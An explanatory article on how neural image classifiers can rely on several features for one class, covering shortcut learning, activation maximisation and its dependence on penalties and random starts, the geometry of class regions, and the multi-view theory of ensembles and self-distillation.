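# Several Features Behind One Class: What Different Explanations of a Neural Classifier Show

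## What it means for one class to rest on several features

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, often photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It learns its sorting rule from labelled examples, without anyone writing the rule down. That rule can use several features to identify one class. The classifier may label one photograph "hummingbird" because of the bird and another because of a garden feeder, and the label alone doesn't show which feature it used. Researchers have built many methods for explaining such labels. Some of these methods give two different explanations when run twice on the same classifier, and it takes care to work out whether the difference comes from the classifier or the method.

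### From pixels to a label

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers that represent the colours of its pixels. The network is made of layers of simple units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. A convolutional network is a common design that applies the same small filters across the whole image. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, describes how the first layers of such a network respond to edges and plain textures, and the last layers to objects or parts of objects.

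The final step is plain arithmetic. Each class has one weight for every unit in the last hidden layer. The class score, also known as the logit, is the weighted sum of those units' activations plus a constant:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048 such units. The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it computes 1,000 scores for each picture. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

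For explaining a class, the score is usually better than the probability, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose there are only two classes, with scores of 5 and 3. The first has a probability of 88%. If the second score drops to 1, that probability rises to 98%, although the evidence for the first class has not changed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking pictures when they generated images to raise a class's score than when they tried to raise its probability. This dependence on other classes may be the reason, though they say probabilities could simply be harder to optimise.

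Training adjusts the weights until the labelled class tends to get the highest score. The labels group the images without specifying what the images in a group have in common, and there is often more than one candidate. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The training images could therefore be classified by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. People go by shape, but a small three-layer network learned position, and when the experimenters moved the objects, it did no better than guessing. More test pictures of the original kind could not have revealed this, because all three rules classify them correctly. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls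 a task underspecified when the data cannot determine which of several predictive features it requires.

What a network learns from a dataset with a loophole also depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule because of how it is built.

### Features, facets and shortcuts

The word "feature" has more than one meaning in this field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a geometric structure in a network's activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network handles it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes that internal vehicle from the content it stands for. Why an image gets its label is a question about content, so here a feature is a property of the input that the class score responds to and that can be present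 or absent independently of other features. Independence matters because if every photograph of a hummingbird included a feeder, and every photograph of a feeder included a hummingbird, no photograph could show which of the two the score depended on.

Features of the same class can also appear separately, and Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used this in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They split an ImageNet classifier's hummingbird score into components that capture how the training images of the class vary. One component corresponded to feeders, which are visible in about 15% of those images. The team then collected web photographs with a feeder and no hummingbird, and showed examples that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Two of these show bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The examples show that a feeder can be enough for the label,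 but not how often it is, because the team selected photographs that fooled all four classifiers.

The feeder is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. A network does not necessarily learn every shortcut in its training data, though. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes classifiers trained on recordings in which a context sound accompanied the target sound. For four pairs, including bird and wind, the classifiers did better when the context sound was present, which is consistent with having learned the shortcut. For dogs and clocks, there was no sign of this.

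A facet is one visually distinct kind of input that raises a class score. The term comes from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), which reports that a single class unit, such as the one for "grocery store", activates for pictures with almost nothing in common. Facets and features need not correspond one to one. A close-up of a perched hummingbird and a distant shot of one hovering at a flower are different facets, yet the same beak and wings might raise the score in both. Conversely, the single facet "hummingbird at a feeder" contains at least two features.

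### How features combine

Two features can combine in different ways. In a disjunctive combination, either one is enough, and adding the other changes nothing. In an additive combination, each contributes its own amount to the score. In a conjunctive combination, a feature counts only when the other is present. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the disjunctive and conjunctive cases with sentences. In a film review, either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to produce the negative effect, which disappears only when both words are masked. "Take it easy" contributes the meaning "calm down" only when all three words are present.

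Invented scores for the hummingbird class make the difference concrete:

| In the image | Disjunctive | Additive | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bird nor feeder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Feeder only | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Both − bird only − feeder only + neither | −5 | 0 | 5 |

The bottom row is what Li and Zhang call the AND interaction of the pair. It is zero when the features add up, positive when they need each other, and negative when one makes the other redundant. Four measurements are enough to compute it. The same scores can, however, be explained in more than one way. An OR effect of 5 produces the scores in the disjunctive column, but so do effects of 5 for the bird, 5 for the feeder and −5 for the pair. Li and Zhang show that OR effects can always be translated into AND effects in this way. They choose the mixture of the two with the smallest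 total size because they argue that people can read it more easily.

The label also depends on the scores of the other classes. In the additive column, if the highest score among the other classes is 2, the bird alone is enough to produce the hummingbird label, and so is the feeder alone, so the label behaves as if the rule were disjunctive. If that score is 6, the label requires both. The photographs of feeders without birds are therefore not enough to determine which rule the hummingbird score follows. One would also need the score with both present. The weighted sum in the last layer does not determine the rule either, because each activation in that sum is already a complicated function of the pixels.

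### Explanations and their random starts

*Feature Visualization* divides explanation methods into two families. The first generates an example of what a network, or part of it, responds to. Applied to a class score, it produces a synthetic image for the whole class, usually by activation maximisation, which changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. The second, attribution, starts from a real image and marks the part responsible for the result. A strict version looks for a minimal sufficient explanation, which is a part of the image that is enough to produce the label but would not be enough if anything were removed from it.

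Both tasks are too large to solve by trying every possibility. A modest colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Even if it is divided into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, there are 2¹⁹⁶ ways to keep some patches and hide the rest, roughly a 1 followed by 59 zeros. Many methods are therefore explanation optimisers, which search for the image, mask or simplified stand-in model that does best on some objective. They improve one candidate bit by bit, often starting from random noise, though Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniform grey image. Other methods involve chance because they sample. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, is usually estimated this way in practice because the number of combinations needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Some methods have no randomness, such as layer-wise relevance propagation,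 a fixed calculation that runs backwards through the network.

A seed is the number that sets a program's random draws. An explanation seed fixes the random start of an explanation search on a finished network, so changing it gives several searches of the same network. A training seed fixes the randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing it gives several networks, which may have learned different things from the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares language models whose training differed only in the seed, and suggests that shortcut learning can be a symptom of ambiguity in what the designers specified.

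Experiments can separate the variation that comes from training from the variation that comes from the explainer. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes 200 text classifiers trained with different seeds and explained by relevance propagation, so that all the variation had to come from training. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the training seed and the explainer's seed one at a time. On their small datasets, with a few hundred to a thousand records, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On the large ones, with about 45,000 records, rerunning the explainer changed them more. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis on classifiers that predict student success, the training seed mattered a great deal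 and the explainer's seed hardly at all. Neither source seems to dominate in general, which is a good reason to report them separately.

### Three questions to keep apart

Explanations of a class can differ even when the network does not respond to different features. If it does respond to different features, it still may not use them on ordinary data.

In one setting, Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on a single credit-risk model. For the same applicant, two runs ranked different inputs as most important in 42.9% of comparisons. Since the model and the applicant stayed the same, the difference comes from SHAP's estimation and is not evidence of several reasons behind the model's output. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that a ranking is accurate. A variant of SHAP that condenses the comparison data was far more stable from run to run, but on the same dataset its three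 top-ranked inputs often differed from those of a reference calculation with the full data.

A network can respond to a feature without using it to classify ordinary inputs. An optimised image can raise a score with fine, noisy patterns that, according to *Feature Visualization*, do not occur in real life. The network's response to these patterns has little bearing on how it classifies photographs. Testing whether a network uses a feature requires removing that feature from ordinary inputs and measuring the effect. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some overlap in wording between the sentences was present in 88.5% of the training examples, and removing it lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 percentage points on average. Six of the suspected shortcuts affected both of the network designs tested, and three affected only one.

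Neuhaus and colleagues ran a similar test on images. They removed the positive contributions of the 322 shortcut components they had found, across 233 ImageNet classes, from a classifier's scores. Accuracy on the normal test set fell only slightly, from 57.4% to 56.8%. The chance that a real member of the class gets a higher probability than a picture showing only the shortcut changed much more, rising from 0.63 to 0.76. Some of the lost accuracy came from test pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly even though cropping had cut the object out.

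Because a shortcut can leave ordinary test results almost unchanged, people use explanations to look for it, and a single explanation can mislead them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. If such a network also responds to signs of disease in the lungs, an explanation that highlights the lungs may be accurate and still not show that the network uses the token.

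The hummingbird class is a similar case. An earlier method explained it through the five units with the most influence on its score. Neuhaus and colleagues compared these with five of their own components, computed on the same network. The five units all responded to similar kinds of picture, and none corresponded to the feeder. One of the components did. The components are built to capture different directions of variation within the class.

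## What a search from random starting points can return

Activation maximisation can end at different images when it starts from different points. The difference can come from the network, from the rule for what counts as a natural image, or from the way the search moves. When a score has only two inputs, we can work out exactly which of these causes it.

### The objective and its penalty

Activation maximisation for a class looks for the image x that makes

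S(x) − λR(x)

as large as possible. S(x) is the class score, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to a classifier trained on ImageNet, with the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty. The search repeats one small step:

new x = x + ε₁ × (gradient of S at x) − ε₂ × (gradient of R at x)

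The gradient of S gives how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the step. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Without a penalty, the search finds images that score highly but mean nothing to people. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), direct ascent on the class probability quickly produced unrecognisable images with a confidence above 99.99%. The penalty R steers the search away from such images. Photographs are mostly smooth and rarely contain extreme colours, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) points out, so a common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists several alternatives.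 One is to blur the image slightly at every step, which works like a penalty without a formula for R. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes keep their score.

Each of these biases the result. Blurring suppresses real edges along with the noise. *Feature Visualization* warns that when the penalty is a trained model of photographs, it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what from the penalty.

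### Three scores with two inputs

Suppose an image has only two adjustable properties, x₁ and x₂, and the search has to stay inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). This limit replaces the penalty. If a step leaves the circle, the search scales the result back to the edge. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a real search with the same limit, which looked for the best input of length 1 for a unit that responds to faces.

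| Class score | Features | Where searches end | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | 2 | (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on the start | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| √(x₁² + x₂²) | 1 | a different point on the circle for each starting direction | 1 |

Let x₁ be the amount of hummingbird and x₂ the amount of feeder. The score max(x₁, x₂) is a disjunctive rule, since either property is enough. If the search starts with more bird than feeder, only x₁ affects the score, so each step adds only bird until the search reaches the edge of the circle and slides along it to (1, 0). If it starts with more feeder, it ends at (0, 1), so for this rule the two answers do correspond to two features.

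With the additive score x₁ + x₂, the gradient is the same everywhere and weights both properties equally. Every search ends at the same blend, (0.71, 0.71), which scores 1.41, while a pure bird or a pure feeder scores only 1. Someone who ran this search a thousand times would get the same answer each time and could easily conclude that there was only one feature. Real class images show something similar. Simonyan and colleagues note that different aspects of a class's appearance appear in a single image, and the survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes "bell pepper" images with pieces of pepper scattered all over them. A picture has room for many things at once, and if each of them adds to the score, the search can raise the score by including them all.

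The third score is the length of x, its distance from the centre. Its gradient points straight outwards, so a search keeps the direction it started in and stops where that direction meets the circle. Every direction gives a different answer, and all the answers score 1. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of two copies of a stripe pattern, with the second copy shifted sideways by a quarter of the pattern's period. Any mixture of the two is the same stripe pattern, with its contrast set by the length of x and its sideways position set by the direction of x. A classifier that detects stripes anywhere would have this score, and two runs would return the same stripes in different places.

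So the number of answers does not determine the number of features, since a search can return one answer when there are two features, or endlessly many when there is only one.

The formulas alone don't determine how many features to count. The table counts the length as one feature, although raising x₁ alone also raises it, and the additive score as two, although it depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. Bird and feeder count as two because either can be in a photograph without the other. The two stripe patterns count as one because they are only reference positions, and any other pair a quarter of a period apart would give the same formula. Counting features therefore takes some knowledge of the inputs, which repeated searches can't supply.

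The penalty can also make one feature look like two. Subtracting a small penalty of 0.1 × x₂² from the length score removes the ring of equally good solutions and leaves only two peaks, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each reached from half of the starts. The split comes from the penalty, since the classifier's score still has only one feature.

### From one blend to two peaks

The additive and disjunctive scores are the two ends of one family, the smooth maximum:

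(1/b) log(exp(b x₁) + exp(b x₂))

For very large b, this is almost exactly max(x₁, x₂). For very small b, it is close to the average of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant, so it ranks images the same way the additive score does. At some value of b in between, the number of different answers the search can return has to change from one to two.

To find where, let t be the angle (in radians) between a point on the circle and the blend at (0.71, 0.71). The score at that point is

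cos(t)/√2 + (1/b) log(2 cosh(b sin(t)/√2))

and for small t this is approximately

a constant + (b/4 − 1/(2√2)) t²

Moving away from the blend lowers the score by shrinking the total x₁ + x₂, but also raises it because the larger property gets extra weight. The decrease is the term 1/(2√2) and the increase is b/4, so they balance at b = √2, or about 1.41. The blend is a peak until b passes that value, when it becomes a low point between two new peaks that move apart as b grows.

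| b | Where searches end |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1.5 | (0.87, 0.50) or (0.50, 0.87) |
| 2 | (0.98, 0.21) or (0.21, 0.98) |
| 5 | (1.00, 0.01) or (0.01, 1.00) |

At b = 2, the blend scores 1.054 and each of the two peaks scores 1.075, about 2% higher. Even with so small a difference, a search ends at the blend only if it starts with exactly equal amounts of both features. A slight change in how a network combines two features can therefore double the number of answers. Just above the threshold, at b = 1.5, each answer still contains a good deal of both features, so two different answers don't necessarily show one feature each.

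### What the share of runs measures

If 80 of 100 runs end at a bird and 20 at a feeder, the 80% measures the size of the bird's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which this particular search ends at the bird. It does not measure how much the network relies on the bird.

With the score max(x₁, 2x₂), the feeder counts double, and its peak scores 2 against the bird's 1. A search reaches the bird's peak if it starts where x₁ is larger than 2x₂. The line between the two basins passes through the centre of the circle, so starts spread evenly over the circle still divide 50–50. They would do so even if the feeder counted a hundred times as much as the bird. If the feeder counts double but the starts come only from the quarter of the circle where both properties are positive, the bird's share drops to about 30%, although the network is unchanged.

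The result also depends on the optimiser. Many searches use preconditioning, which rescales the gradient so that the search moves faster in some directions than in others. *Feature Visualization* explains that this leaves the optima where they are but can stretch and shrink their basins, and so change which optimum a search reaches. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), replacing the circle with a penalty of half the squared length keeps the peaks at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the start (−0.5, −0.6), ordinary ascent in small steps ends at (1, 0). If the search moves ten times as fast along x₂, x₂ overtakes x₁ almost immediately and the search ends at (0, 1) instead. As that factor grows, the share of starts within the circle that end at (1, 0) falls from 50% towards 37.5%.

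Preconditioning can even make a continuous range of answers look like separate groups. With the length score and the same penalty, every point on the circle is an equally good solution. But when the search starts from faint noise near the centre, as image searches often do, the faster movement along x₂ takes almost every start close to (0, 1) or (0, −1). The start (0.007, 0.007), for example, ends near (0.01, 1.00). Clustering the results would therefore give two groups, both created by the optimiser.

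It is harder to say whether this happens with real images. The preconditioning in *Feature Visualization* scales the spatial frequencies of an image to equal energy and separates its colour channels, and it produces images that look quite different from those of ordinary ascent. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether it changes which optimum the search reaches or only reaches the same one sooner. Ordinary ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was slow and had not settled. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce noisy patterns even with all the penalties switched off. If a search stops before it reaches a peak, it returns a point on the way, and the share of runs then also depends on the number of steps.

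Adding random noise at every step can give the shares a more useful meaning. Nguyen and colleagues interpret such a search as drawing samples from a probability distribution, the product of how plausible an image is and how probable the class is given that image. If the search runs long enough to move between solutions, the time it spends near each one reflects that solution's probability. But this probability depends on the model of plausible images as much as on the classifier, and practical versions set the sizes of the three terms (class, plausibility and noise) separately, so the time spent matches the probability less closely. Measuring how much a network relies on a feature in ordinary photographs takes removal tests like those on the hummingbird classifier.

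### How much room a search has

When a search covers thousands of pixel values instead of two properties, it matters how much of the space of images scores highly. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) estimated this in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

The method relies on the fact that two flat surfaces placed at random generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In a three-dimensional room, an endless line will almost always hit an endless plane but will usually miss another line. So in a space of 3,072 dimensions, if random flat cuts of dimension d are just large enough to hit a region reliably, the region has a dimension of about 3,072 − d.

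Fort and colleagues took a training image from another class and searched for the target class only within a random cut of dimension d through that image. They did this ten times for each value of d and recorded the highest target-class probability that the search reached. They estimated the dimension of the class's region from the value of d at which this probability reached 50%. For a ResNet with more than 90% accuracy, cuts of a few dozen dimensions were enough, so the region of every class had a dimension above 3,000. The photographs themselves vary in far fewer dimensions, as three ways of measuring the dimension of a single class of photographs gave 98, 260 and 4.5.

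The estimated "dimension" describes how wide the set of images with a class probability above 50% looks from the starting image, and Fort and colleagues average it over many starting images. In the ordinary sense, the set has all 3,072 dimensions because it is a solid region. A high estimate means that even a search confined to a few random directions will probably find the class.

The dimension of a region does not measure how many features the network uses for a class. When Fort and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so that the images in a class had nothing systematic in common, the regions had a lower dimension than with real labels. If dimension measured how many different reasons a network has for a label, we would expect it to be higher with shuffled labels, since the network had to memorise unrelated images under one label. Averaging the predictions of several separately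 trained networks also lowered the dimension, and for small groups the reduction was roughly proportional to the number of networks. This suggests that many of the images one network confidently accepts are specific to that network.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, later measured the regions with a procedure much closer to an explanation search. They started from random noise, raised the class probability until it passed 90%, and repeated this to collect many samples. They then calculated the participation ratio, which estimates in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' main directions, it is

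(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The figures for photographs are not settled, because Fort and colleagues had obtained 260 for CIFAR-10 classes with a measure of the same name. Both 10 and 260 are still far below the 3,060 for the network's region.

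Nearly all of these samples look like noise, largely because the search starts from noise. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its own participation ratio is close to the maximum. Salvatore and colleagues also found that in the networks with the highest dimensions, the search hardly had to move before it reached the target class. Most of the samples' variety therefore comes from the starting points. The argument about the network still holds, because the network does assign all those noise images to the target class. For explanation, though, it means that an unpenalised search will return a different image from almost every starting point, whatever features the network uses.

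The two-input scores are another example. The endpoints of max(x₁, x₂), the score with two features, have the lower participation ratio. They lie at two points and vary along a single line, so their ratio is 1. The endpoints of the length score are spread around a circle, so their ratio is 2.

Training can lower the dimension of the region a network assigns to a class. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks with different resistance to adversarial examples, images with a small change, usually invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong label. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most resistant networks. It was lower still for a few classes, and some samples became recognisable. One network produced a horse, a dog and a deer from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. By contrast, Fort and colleagues had found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were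 more robust to random noise and other image corruptions. Both results may be right, because they concern different kinds of robustness and different measures of dimension.

### Whether different answers are connected

Two searches might end at separate peaks or at two points in one large region. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by looking for paths between images that a network confidently assigns to the same class. They measured confidence by the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the class probability. Their threshold was a loss of 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%.

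Gradually blending one image into the other traces a straight line between them. The method finds the point B on this line where the loss is highest, then adjusts B to lower the loss, moving only at right angles to the line, to obtain a new point B′. The new path runs straight from the first image to B′ and then straight to the second. If the loss is still too high somewhere along this path, the method repeats the procedure on that stretch.

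In one experiment, Vrabel and colleagues generated two images for the class "golf ball" by activation maximisation on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. One image partly resembles a golf ball and the other contains only noise-like patterns. Both had practically zero loss, and after a single round of the procedure, so did the whole path between them. The researchers had used different penalties and transformations to make the images differ, so the pair also shows how strongly those choices affect the resulting image.

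A path like this does not prove that both images get their scores from one feature. The score max(x₁, x₂), for example, has two features. Along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the score is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it is 0.5. Moving that point at right angles to the line, to (0.71, 0.71), gives a new path on which the score never falls below 0.71. A test would therefore find one connected region at any threshold up to 0.71 and two separate regions above it.

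Near-zero loss along a path does not show that the class score stays equally high, because the loss flattens out at high scores. With a single competing class, the loss falls to about 0.001 when the target class leads by about 7. If two peaks had a lead of 30 and the lowest point on the path between them had a lead of 15, the loss would be practically zero at all three. To see whether the peaks are separate, one would have to follow the class score itself along the path.

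The images on such a path may not be natural intermediate forms either. For two photographs of jackfruit, B is a double exposure of both, and B′ was nearly indistinguishable from it. The largest change to any pixel was 1–5% of the brightest value in the image. Vrabel and colleagues note that this resembles how people make adversarial examples. They also measured the loss along the straight line between paired images. Across 5,000 pairs of real photographs of the same class, the median peak loss was 1.79, a class probability of about 17%. Across 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial image, it was 5.99, or about 0.25%. So the loss along the straight line gives some information about how alike two inputs are to the network, and repairing the path removes much of it.

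Even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, Vrabel and colleagues found a path of four straight segments between two optimised inputs, with a loss below 0.001 throughout. They conjecture that in spaces of very high dimension, almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected. Their argument treats neighbouring small cubes of the input space as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If the conjecture is right, connection is mostly a result of geometry and is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

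Research on whole label regions, where a class only has to score higher than the others, supports the same conclusion. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports a continuous path between every two tested points in the same region. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ship images stayed within the class, and chains of such lines connected every pair. Separate pieces are possible in principle. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) constructs a small network with a class that covers all inputs where x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4, although both pieces still depend on the same quantity.

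The most recent study, *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026), looks for holes as well as paths. Swaminathan and Akgün connected four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with a continuous sheet of images that all keep the label. When a point of the sheet fell outside the class, they moved it back in with a targeted change to the image. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, checking down to a resolution of about half a brightness level per pixel. In an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole unless the hole was smaller than that resolution. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had first adjusted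 the scores of the random networks so that these networks predicted more than one class.

These results concern labels. Within the region with a given label, the areas of very high score could still have holes or be split into pieces. But a hole would not mean there is a second feature. The length score has only one feature, yet the images above any positive threshold form a ring around an empty centre.

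## Whether training teaches a network several features for one label

An explanation search can find two features only if the network has learned both. When several properties of the training images predict the label, one is usually enough to fit most of the images, and training may stall before the network learns the others.

### The multi-view theory

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. It usually gives better labels than any one of them, even if the networks differ only in their training seed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain the gain by supposing that each network learns only some of the features of a class. Headlights, wheels or windows alone are enough to identify a car, but a car photographed from the front may show no wheels. A network that has learned headlights will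 label that photograph correctly, while one that has learned only wheels will not.

Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of the images contain both features, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. Each image also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of the normal strength, much as a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye.

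A network's random starting weights match one of a class's two features slightly better than the other. In the proof, a unit's output grows with the fourth power of its input while the input is small, so the training updates to its weights grow with the cube. A feature with a 10% stronger initial match therefore gets updates about a third larger, and the network soon learns it much more strongly than the other.

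Suppose the network learns the first feature before the second. It then correctly labels the 80% of images with both features and the 10% with only the first, and these images almost stop affecting the weights. Under the usual training objective, the push that an image gives to the score of its own class is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. With two classes, the push starts at about 0.5 and falls to 0.007 once the correct class's score is 5 higher than the other's. The network therefore learns little about the second feature from the images that have both.

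The remaining 10% of images have only the second feature. The network fits them by memorising accidental details of each image, which is possible because there are so few. In the example settings of the proof, a training set with k classes has about k^0.2 images per class that lack one of the features. For 100 classes, that is two or three, although Allen-Zhu and Li state that the result extends to training sets of other sizes. The network reaches 100% accuracy on the training images but 90% on new ones, where the memorised details don't help.

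The formal theorem concerns a two-layer convolutional network and a large number of classes. The symbol μ stands for the share of all images in which one of the class's two features is missing or weak. A network that has learned one feature per class should get about half of these wrong, and the theorem confirms this with high probability:

| Classifier | Share of new images it labels wrongly | Errors in 10,000 images if μ = 20% |
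|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | 980 to 1,020 |
| Ensemble | at most 0.01μ | at most 20 |
| One network after self-distillation | at most 0.26μ | at most 520 |

The detailed statement for the ensemble sets a stricter limit of 0.001μ, or 2 errors. If each network learns one of two features at random, the chance that ten networks all miss a particular feature is 1 in 1,024, so a small ensemble is enough.

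Self-distillation means training a network to reproduce the output probabilities of another network of the same design. These probabilities carry more information than the label. If the first network has learned a cat feature, it gives "cat" a slightly higher probability when an image of a car contains a faint trace of that feature, and the second network can match this only by learning the feature too. In the theorem, the second network learns the first network's features as well as those it would have learned on its own. If each set is a random half of all the features, the second network ends up with about three quarters of them, and the error falls from μ/2 to μ/4.

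The 20% in the table comes from the thought experiment. The theorem assumes that μ shrinks as the number of classes grows, and it describes a limit far from any real dataset. In the example settings, the "weak" feature has a strength of roughly k^(−0.01), which is about 0.95 with 100 classes and would take 10¹⁰⁰ classes to fall to 0.1. The theorem shows that the mechanism can occur, but I would not plug real numbers into its bounds, even though the appendix allows a wider range of settings.

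When each class has two features, the theory predicts that a network learns only one of them per class, and that different networks learn different ones. Repeated explanation searches on one such network would therefore not find the second feature, because that network has not learned it. When a class has more than two features, each network learns a subset, which may contain several. Their contributions then add up in the class score, even though any one of them may be enough for the label.

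### Evidence from averaged networks

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the theory on CIFAR-100 with several designs. These are the accuracies for ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers:

| Classifier | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| One network (average of ten) | 71.66% |
| Ensemble of the ten | 76.85% |
| Ten networks trained together as one large network | 68.88% |
| One network trained to reproduce the ensemble's outputs | 73.74% |
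| One network after self-distillation | 73.14% |

The ensemble's gain of 5.2 points does not come from its size, because a joint network of the same size did worse than a single network. A few failed training runs don't explain the gain either, because the ten accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. The gain also depends on the data, since averaging barely helped when the inputs were random numbers labelled by another network.

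If networks trained to reproduce an ensemble have learned all its features, averaging several of them should bring no further gain. For ResNet-34, averaging still raised accuracy by 2.0 points, from 73.57% to 75.60%. This is well below the 5.2 points gained by averaging the original networks, so these networks still differ from one another, but less than the original ones do.

All of this evidence is indirect, because an ensemble helps whenever its members make different mistakes, whatever the reason. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a more direct experiment by splitting up a network's channels, the separate maps that its filters produce from an image. They divided the 128 channels of an intermediate layer into eight groups of 16 and trained a new upper part of the network on each group. A single network's accuracy fell from 78.53% with all the channels to 74.93% with one group. But an ensemble of the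 eight networks reached 81.74%, close to the 81.84% reached by an ensemble of eight networks with all the channels.

So an eighth of the channels is enough to label most of the images, and different subsets of that size complement one another. But the channels need not correspond to wheels and headlights. Several of them may carry versions of the same visual property, and a network that has all 128 may use only a few. The experiment shows that the information is redundant, as the theory requires, but not which part of it an ordinary network uses. Allen-Zhu and Li also present heatmaps in which ten networks classify cars by different parts, though such maps can differ even when the networks use the same parts.

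### The objection from repeated self-distillation

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, derived a further prediction from the theory. If a student network learns its teacher's features and adds some of its own, then a student of that student should learn still more features, and accuracy should rise with every round. They ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two network designs, with and without strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and with three weightings of the true labels relative to the teacher's outputs.

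The first round raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, but only two combinations improved in every round. In a typical sequence for ResNet-18, the original teacher's accuracy was 95.57%, and successive rounds gave 95.80%, 95.58% and 95.62%.

In theory, if each student retains all its teacher's features and learns its own at random, the share of missing features halves each round, and so does the gain. After a first gain of 0.23 points, the next two should be about 0.12 and 0.06 points. Gains that small are easy to miss when three repetitions of the same experiment have standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.15 points. Allen-Zhu and Li had already noted that further rounds add very little. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the second round, because without augmentation accuracy fell in all six combinations, in most of them by about 0.2 points, which cancelled most or all of the first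 gain.

This counts against the idea that features accumulate from teacher to student. It is much weaker evidence about whether separate networks learn different features, because Pham and colleagues measured accuracy and did not check which features any network had learned. The theorem also covers only one round.

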